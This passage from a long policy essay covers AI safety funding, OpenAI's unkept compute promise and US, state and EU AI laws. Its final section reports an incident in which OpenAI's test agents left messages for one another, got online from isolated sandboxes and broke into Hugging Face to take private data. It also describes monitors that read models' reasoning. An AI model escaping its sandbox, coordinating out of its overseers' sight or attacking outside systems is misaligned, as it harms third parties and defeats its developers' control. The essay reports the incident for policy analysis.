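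That project is part of the Alignment Project, an international grant programme run by the British institute. The programme began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, and had £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes grants to mathematicians, economists and physicists as well as computer scientists. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, is using its grant to build a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning.

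One list of individual grants suggests that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023. The funder survey suggests the opposite, since Coefficient Giving alone gave more than four times the British institute's annual budget in 2025. Government funding matters less than what governments can obtain without paying, such as access to unreleased models.

### OpenAI's promise of compute

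OpenAI founded a team called Superalignment in July 2023, five weeks after its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement. The team was to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Companies train their models partly on human judgements of the models' answers, and this training stops working if people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, and to test it by deliberately training faulty models to see whether its methods caught them. It would then use a great deal of compute to do research at a scale no human team could match.

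OpenAI's superalignment plan depended more on compute than on staff. *Introducing Superalignment* promised to dedicate 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that share, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI's managers also routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the New Yorker (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). A summary of it, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, often on the company's oldest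 hardware.

The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work towards the total. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 per cent of the total three years later.

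In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned. OpenAI closed the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other work. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had lost out to products.

Internal politics contributed to the team's shortage of compute. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and after Altman returned, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its budget. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that dispute, though another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

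In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system smarter than themselves. After the team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasize testing the models it was developing over theories about controlling future ones. Such testing is also technical safety work, but it addresses nearer-term problems.

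Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, including John Schulman, one of its founders. Some of them continued similar work elsewhere, so the field lost less than OpenAI did. Leike now leads a safety team at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded.

OpenAI made its promise when public interest was high, and no outsider had the power to check whether the company kept it. With no watchdog like the nuclear industry's INPO, the Superalignment team could complain only to its own managers.

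### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had 400 staff in 2022 (about 300 technical and 100 non-technical) and 1,100 in 2025 (about 600 technical and 500 non-technical). The figure for each organisation is an educated guess based on its website, its publications and its staff's LinkedIn profiles.

The guesses are probably too low. The count includes 50 technical staff at the British institute, which says it has more than 100. A reader of the analysis noted that its estimates for past years kept rising as the author discovered people who had already been working in the field, and calculated that the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. The earliest figure, however, is probably too high, because the analysis assumes that each organisation always had as many staff as it has now. Another reader, who had been in the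 field in 2015, remembered at most 30 researchers, compared with about 50 in the analysis.

A broader definition changes the total even more. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model until it gives better answers. Most of them work at AI companies. Their work makes chatbots less likely to give dangerous advice, but also more pleasant to use and easier to sell, so it is hard to decide whether to count it as safety research. Officials had the same trouble classifying nanotechnology research.

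### The safety share

The entries for 2025 come to roughly $700 million. Companies and investors worldwide put around $250 billion into AI in 2024, on a broad count that includes takeovers, which gives a rough share:

$0.7 billion / $250 billion ≈ 0.3%

The share would be lower without the policy work and campaigning. Counting only the technical team's $140 million from Coefficient Giving, for example, brings it below 0.2 per cent. But the true share depends mostly on how much the companies spend on their own research, which they do not publish. If that is much more than the estimate based on salaries, the share could be several times higher. One per cent of $250 billion would be $2.5 billion, more than three times everything else in the calculation.

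The share is somewhat higher when measured by staff. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at the most safety-minded of five large AI companies and less than 1 per cent at the least safety-minded. The reported 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute is in the same range. These shares measure different things, but all are far below the roughly 37 per cent for nuclear research in the mid-1980s, a figure that excludes the cost of building plants.

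It is harder to say whether safety's share has risen since the warnings. Philanthropic funding for AI safety was more than four times as high in 2025 as in 2022, so it may have grown faster than AI investment as a whole, but it probably did not keep up with investment in the leading companies. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, more than a hundred times what the three main philanthropic funds gave to AI safety that year. Technical safety staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. But another reader of the headcount analysis estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, which would make it 2.2 to 2.7 times as large over the same period. Safety's share of researchers would then have fallen by between a tenth and a quarter.

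### How much the alarm added

AI safety funding had been growing for years before the public took much notice. In January 2015 researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research that year. The resulting grants brought new university researchers into the field in 2016. As with nanotechnology, experts' concern was enough to attract money. By 2022 annual philanthropic funding was more than 40 times its 2015 level, though the figures for the two years come from different counting methods.

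Philanthropic funding for AI safety then fell in 2023, the year of the open letters. The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 affected funding in 2023 more than public concern did. The FTX Future Fund, set up by the exchange's owners, had given about $32 million to AI safety in 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that all the causes the fund supported together lost several hundred million dollars a year in expected grants.

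The recovery also depended on a few rich donors. Moskovitz had been paying for AI safety research since 2015, so the warnings of 2023 did not prompt him to start, though they may have encouraged him to give more. Much of the growth expected in 2026 comes from people and organisations made rich by the AI boom. Investment in AI has both sped up development and increased the money available for safety, which helps to explain why safety spending can rise while its share stays small.

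ChatGPT itself convinced many computer scientists that advanced AI might arrive sooner than they had thought, and better models gave safety researchers something concrete to study. As with Three Mile Island, the effect of public fear is therefore hard to isolate. Some researchers would have changed fields after using ChatGPT even if newspapers had ignored the subject.

The headcount analysis found 604 technical safety researchers in 2025, compared with the 484 predicted by a curve fitted to the 2022 data. By this rough measure, the warnings, ChatGPT and new wealth together added at most 120 researchers, and some of those 120 are people the earlier count had missed. About 240 of the 604 worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later, but many would presumably have found safety jobs elsewhere otherwise.

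Public alarm probably had its largest effect on governments. Britain announced its taskforce a month after the pause letter and founded its institute within the year. Some of the preparation must have come before the letter, since officials can hardly have planned a £100 million programme in a month, but ministers probably would not have given the subject such prominence without the publicity. Non-technical staff also grew from about 100 to 500, much faster than technical staff. One would expect this if the warnings mainly created demand for people who could advise politicians, though better counting may account for part of the difference.

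### Can research absorb billions?

By 2026 some people in the field thought it would soon have more money than it could use. The OpenAI Foundation held about $180 billion in OpenAI shares, and Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. According to one argument that circulated that year, research could not absorb such sums because only a few thousand people worked on AI risks. The field also had only 30 to 60 grantmakers, three of whom had handled all $140 million of Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025.

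Proponents of this argument wanted donors to put billions into advertising, films, lobbying and elections, fields that already have the staff to spend it. They pointed out that companies can ignore safety research unless the law requires them to use it, and that research cannot prevent harm from systems that work as designed, such as military targeting software. They also thought public concern was too weak to move politicians. In a spring 2026 poll, voters placed AI near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the cost of living.

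*Safety Spending at Scale* accepts that trained researchers are the main shortage until spending reaches about $10 billion a year, but says money can reduce this shortage. It argues that donors could transform the field within three to five years if they paid for training as well as research. Some evidence supports this. A leading training programme accepted only about 60 of its 460 applicants in 2023. The research group FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

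The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first round of grants, and its reviewers shortlisted 101, of which 60 were funded. If everyone on the shortlist was worth funding, the programme missed 41 good projects, which would have cost tens of millions of pounds at most. This suggests that the field could use more money immediately, but not billions.

Safety research could spend much more on compute without hiring many more people. The Superalignment team had the staff and ideas for more ambitious experiments but lacked the chips to run them, and researchers outside the companies usually have far fewer chips. The advocates of political spending also wanted donors to buy compute for safety research and to pay senior researchers enough to leave jobs making AI more capable. They disagreed with their critics mainly about what to do first.

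Their strongest point is that good research does not help if companies don't use it. But a law can require only what engineers know how to do. The NIH could insist on weakened bacteria because biologists could breed them, but nobody yet has an alignment method reliable enough for a regulator to require. Money for campaigns would also not fund technical safety work, and would reduce that work if donors took it from research budgets. The campaigns might eventually lead to more safety work if they resulted in a law that made companies pay for testing, but they would also give those companies a reason to spend on politics themselves.

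## Artificial intelligence: rules and political backlash, 2023 to mid-2026

A law that makes AI companies test their models before release gives them a reason to hire safety staff even if no donor funds the work. After the warnings of 2023, politicians in the United States and Europe proposed several such laws. By mid-2026 the European Union had one, three American states had passed weaker versions, and part of the industry was spending heavily to stop the states from going further.

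### The order of October 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), seven months after the letter asking for a pause. The order's reporting duties applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any company was known to have used at the time. Companies planning to build such a model had to tell the government how they would protect its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The order did not require models to pass these tests, and until the government had written guidance on them, companies had to report only the ones they had chosen to run.

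The order gave most of the technical work to government agencies. It required the Department of Energy to build tools for checking whether a model could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. The government set up its AI safety institute inside NIST to do part of this work.

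Alarm explains only part of this, because the order built on a framework for managing AI risks that NIST had published in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. But Biden was also personally worried about AI, and his deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that watching a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI had added to Biden's concerns.

President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, calling the duty to share safety tests burdensome and bad for innovation, according to CIO Dive. The government lost its right to see the companies' test results, but the companies could keep testing, since the order had never required it.

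### Strict bills and mild laws

California's Senate Bill 1047, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required much more. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed good security, a way to shut the model down promptly and a procedure for testing whether it could cause mass casualties. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess the danger, add safeguards and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Most of these duties would have required engineers, for example to build the shutdown mechanism and design the tests.

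The bill set off an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). OpenAI opposed it. A Meta executive told legislators that the bill relied on "standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. This was a fair point about alignment methods, but the bill mostly asked for "reasonable care", which courts have long expected of industries without detailed standards.

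Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a reason to cover more models, but he also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large ones. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

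A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls its approach "very light-touch". A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law sets no standard that the framework must meet. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 so that an auditing industry had time to develop, but legislators dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents.

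The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI had put its promise of compute for the Superalignment team into such a framework, California could have fined it for breaking the promise. But the maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as "large". The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less.

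New York followed a similar path in a few months. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, negotiated a compromise. Hochul signed the act in December and the final amendments in March 2026.

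| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against catastrophe | Required | Company describes its own | Required | Company describes its own |
| Release of unreasonably risky models | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
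| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | Never | January 2027 |

The amended RAISE Act also stopped covering distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train to imitate larger ones. But it created an office with no equivalent in California. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* places the office within the state's financial regulator, funds it with fees from the large developers and lets it write further rules. Downs would expect such an office to outlast the public's interest.

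Both laws are close to symbolic rules, because they require reports about safety work but not much of the work itself. The incident reports could still be useful, since biosafety researchers have struggled for years without good accident records. But the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if somebody is hurt, while a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury, provided the deception clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

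Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported both laws, along with a transparency law that Illinois passed in early 2026, and defends starting with disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that nobody knew enough about the risks in 2023 and 2024 to write good detailed rules, a problem Anthropic had seen in its own voluntary policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. The figure is only an illustration, and Amodei's company would have to obey the rules, but minor requirements could plausibly crowd out work on larger risks.

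By mid-2026 Amodei wanted binding rules. He proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain size for its ability to assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research. The government could block a model that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. His proposal was at least as strict as SB 1047, a bill he had mixed feelings about two years earlier.

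### Europe's duties

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, an obvious step after ChatGPT. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with voluntary codes, but public alarm probably made them harder to remove. The duties stayed in the Act and began to apply in August 2025.

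The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow the code are complying with the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

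Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art. If researchers publish a better test, a company cannot simply keep using its old one, so progress in safety research raises the legal standard. The law firm Kennedys notes that companies must also repeat lighter evaluations during a model's life and show why its remaining risks are acceptable.

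Signatories also have to file a lot of paperwork. They send regulators a safety framework and a report on each model before its release. They have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, according to BCLP, another law firm. Much of this paperwork depends on tests that somebody has to carry out, so producing it involves some safety work. Enforcement is the weak point, because companies largely judge their own risks and the Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

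### The institutes change their names

In February 2025 governments met in Paris for the third in a series of AI summits. The first, in Britain in 2023, had been about safety. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" to discuss the technology's risks.

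Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on crime and national security, including AI's use in making weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. The change did little obvious harm to technical safety work, as the institute kept testing leading models and launched the Alignment Project that July.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, but would also defend American companies against foreign rules. Wired had reported in March that NIST had left AI safety out of its new agreement with outside researchers and was asking them to reduce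 "ideological bias". This changed the research itself, though nobody has published figures on how many projects it affected.

### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump instead ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

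Companies and investors were also preparing for elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million. That is more than philanthropists gave to all AI safety work in 2023. The committee chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

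David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, blamed a "doomer industrial complex", by which he meant a network of organisations that rich donors paid to spread fear. In October 2025 he also accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to get rules that would hurt its smaller competitors.

Sacks was right that the money came from few people, since Coefficient Giving alone provided most of it. But this does not show that the donors were wrong about the danger or that they created the public's concern. Most people surveyed about AI in 2023 had probably never heard of the donors, and many were worried about their jobs.

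### Alarm, money or China?

The political spending would probably have happened without the warnings, because an industry with a lot to lose from regulation has reason to spend even if no one calls it dangerous. Andreessen Horowitz had already helped to fund Fairshake, a committee that spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections to get friendlier rules for cryptocurrency, which hardly anyone thinks could wipe out humanity. One of Fairshake's strategists went on to help run Leading the Future.

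Rivalry with China also began before ChatGPT's release, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, which gave opponents of regulation a new argument just as Trump took office. The White House called its July 2025 plan *Winning the AI Race* and aimed to remove "onerous regulation", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

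Some of the hostility was ordinary party politics. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said imposed left-wing ideas. The order did cover civil rights and workers as well as dangerous models, so people could support repeal without rejecting the warnings about extinction.

Alarm still affected whom the industry attacked and how. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were responses to fear of catastrophe, and without them the industry would have had less to lobby against and no particular reason to target Bores. The warnings also gave opponents a label, "doomer", for anyone who wanted a safety test. So alarm probably explains a small part of the industry's political spending and a larger part of the hostility towards people who work on safety.

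In 2026 the Trump administration partly reversed itself. That spring Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that officials feared for banks and power grids. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought was too long. The order explicitly rules out licensing, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports.

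The order gives government staff real testing work, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected CAISI to play a meaningful part. Companies can refuse to take part, though, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that this could leave gaps. CIO Dive attributes the reversal to Mythos. If that is right, one demonstration of what a model could do changed this administration's policy more than two years of open letters did. Amodei thinks public anger at unregulated AI also helped, but the two causes are hard to separate because the news about Mythos was itself frightening.

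### Threats to leave

Opponents of AI rules often predict that companies will move away. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin and Paris. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. The RAISE Act likewise applies to models that operate even partly in New York.

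OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all still headquartered in California in mid-2026. This is only weak evidence that rules do not drive companies away, because SB 1047 never took effect and SB 53 requires little. Musk announced in 2024 that he would move SpaceX and X from California to Texas, but he was complaining about a law on schools and transgender pupils, and a few weeks later he publicly supported SB 1047.

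Companies have been quicker to withhold products. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the country's privacy regulator objected to how it handled personal data. Meta, whose dispute with European regulators was mainly about training models on people's data, kept some models that can interpret images out of the European Union in 2024. Apple delayed its AI features there until 2025, blaming a competition law. These cases show that rules can keep AI products out of a market, but none of the rules came from alarm about AI catastrophe.

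So far, the evidence that AI companies are relocating is much weaker than it was for GM crop companies. BASF was leaving customers who did not want its seeds, whereas Europeans and Californians kept using chatbots. The more serious worry is that Chinese AI companies would overtake American ones that slowed down, even if no company relocated.

### Frightening people on purpose

The AI researcher Katja Grace addressed that worry in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She was puzzled that people who thought AI might kill everyone rarely considered trying to slow it down. She pointed out that societies have held back other valuable technologies, including nuclear power and some kinds of medical research. She also doubted that AI was an ordinary arms race, because a country gains nothing by winning a race to build something that destroys it.

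A simple example shows what her argument depends on. Suppose a government values winning at 100, staying out at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it puts the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 5 per cent, racing is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

and it will race. At 10 per cent the result is 90 − 100 = −10, and it will stay out. Persuading governments that the danger is real can therefore change what they want to do. But the example assumes that a country which stays out is safe. If its rival carries on, it faces much the same danger and loses the race as well. Grace's best reply is that the rival's leaders don't want to die either, so campaigners should try to persuade them too.

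In a 2023 essay, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argued for taking this message to the public. Many AI safety specialists preferred to work quietly with companies and officials. Elmore argued that they depended too much on the companies' goodwill, while ordinary people already favoured caution and could easily understand a demand to stop until AI was safe. She also argued that loud outsiders would make moderate proposals look more reasonable. SB 53 passed after a stricter bill had failed, which is consistent with this last claim, but the stricter bill may equally have used up support that could have produced a better law.

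Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, replied to the campaigners in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that alignment researchers learn by trying their methods on capable models and seeing what goes wrong. During a pause they would have only old models to test, so their work would become more speculative. Chips would keep improving, so when the pause ended, companies could suddenly train far more powerful models. If only some countries paused, AI research would continue in places where people cared less about safety.

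Supporters of a pause can answer that researchers still understand existing models poorly and have years of work to do on them. The Superalignment team had models to study but too few chips. A pause could also limit the number of chips that companies buy. Belrose's objection about other countries is harder to answer, because an effective pause would need inspections that China and the United States have never agreed to. The pauses in biology suggest that the value of a pause depends heavily on how people use the time. Biologists used the one before Asilomar to agree on safeguards, while the American pause on pathogen research produced little more than a review procedure.

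It is also unclear whether frightening people makes them act sensibly. The psychologist Kim Witte, who studied health campaigns, argued that fear works if people believe they can do something about the danger, and that otherwise they manage their fear by avoiding the subject or denying the problem. A more encouraging 2015 review of 127 papers, led by Melanie Tannenbaum, found that frightening messages generally worked, especially when they told people what to do. It found no circumstances in which they clearly backfired. Most such messages ask people to change their own behaviour, for example by stopping smoking, whereas AI campaigners are asking them to change government policy.

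Some critics think the alarm serves AI companies. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm later backed Leading the Future, borrowed an old comparison with the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it raised their profits. He saw sincere AI campaigners as the Baptists, and executives who wanted the government to protect them from competitors as the bootleggers. A few weeks earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, which fit Andreessen's argument.

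The companies' later behaviour mostly contradicts this. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against state rules. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it burdens start-ups less than the leading companies. Anthropic fits the theory better, because it supported SB 53 and now wants compulsory testing that a large company can easily afford. The scare over CT scanners also helped established manufacturers, but patients still got safer machines. Whether compulsory testing would do as much for the public depends partly on who chooses the testers. Amodei's proposal would let the government do the testing itself or authorise private organisations to do it.

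## Artificial intelligence: the alarm of autumn 2026

The warnings of 2023 were about accidents that might happen. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) By October most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and the heads of the leading companies had signed a safety accord at the White House. As at Three Mile Island, the same accident both taught engineers something and frightened the public, so the order of events matters in working out what the fear achieved.

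### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI merged safety into its research organisation in July, the month of the attack, but the merger can't have started the trouble, which began in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant the agents in certain training runs to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May one of them left a message where others could read it, and by 26 May agents had found a way online. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, security staff opened an investigation, closed the gaps they found and let testing resume. Those leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

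The tests measured how well models could break into software, and OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards it gives to customers. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, pooled what they found and, from about 10 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly expected the grading software to check how they had got it, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

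Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff connected it to the attack the next day, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers considered the incident the first real case of an AI system escaping its developer's control. The immediate damage was limited, though similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

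Pressure on OpenAI came first from its own industry. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face wanted the full records of what the agents had done and $100 million of compute. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

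Other companies moved to protect themselves from new rules. Within days of the disclosure, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Anthropic did not. OpenAI's models were not open, but many people expected open models to reach the same level within three to six months, and users can sometimes remove their safeguards. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies also formed an alliance to build open-source tools for defending computer systems. These tools may limit the damage from the next attack, but they do not make a model any less likely to attack, so they are closer to the fireproof charging cupboard than to the redesigned battery.

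### A partial pause

A disputed report in August claimed that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the group that assessed whether its models could cause severe harm. Such disputes are hard to settle from outside. If a company moves the same people to another department, it can be true both that the team was disbanded and that its work is unchanged. It would be more informative to know how many people did the tests before and after the change.

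OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. On the same day METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published their own investigation of why the agents had misbehaved. By then OpenAI had moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Some research was slowly restarting under new controls, but the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

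The new safety work closely followed what had gone wrong. OpenAI isolated its test computers more thoroughly and began rewarding models for recognising an impossible task and stopping. It built training exercises in which a model should distrust instructions from other agents. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the engineers had been responding mainly to headlines, one would expect more work on dangers that were in the news but played no part in the accident, such as biological weapons. OpenAI also attributed the changes to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. The accident and Astra therefore explain most of the engineering, without public fear as a cause.

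Outside pressure probably had more influence on what OpenAI disclosed. The company admitted that staff had seen warning signs in May and that it already had a monitoring system but had not switched it on for these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If OpenAI had investigated quietly, it would have had little reason to publish any of this.

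Concern inside OpenAI had apparently not been enough. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in late September that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Scanner manufacturers had also known about radiation doses for years before patients became frightened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security failure, and only later as a case of models choosing bad strategies for hard tasks. Better security would have been a reasonable response to a security failure, but a model that cheats when it is stuck also needs different training.

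The most expensive change was monitoring. An automated system now reads the reasoning that OpenAI's more capable models write out as they work, and flags signs of misbehaviour. It added about 20 per cent to compute costs. If a training run used to cost 100, it now costs 120, and monitoring accounts for

20 / 120 ≈ 17%

of the new total. That is a remarkable share beside the 1 to 2 per cent of compute that the Superalignment team reportedly received, but the two figures measure different things. The 17 per cent applies only to work that the system monitors. Much of it is also a running cost, like a night guard's wages, which buys detection but few new ideas about how to make a model behave well. Monitoring resembles the dose alerts on CT scanners, while the new training methods are closer to the technique that reduced the dose. OpenAI has not published what it spends on those.

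### Warnings from insiders, and what the public thought

September's warnings came from people who knew the technology well. Jacob Coxon's resignation drew attention, as did an estimate by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, of the risk of human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive gave the warning with the most detailed plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up.

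Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also refused to treat the attack as one company's failure, because less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The forecast is his own judgement, and the damage in July was minimal. But neither reason was public opinion, so his warning was more a cause of the alarm than a result of it.

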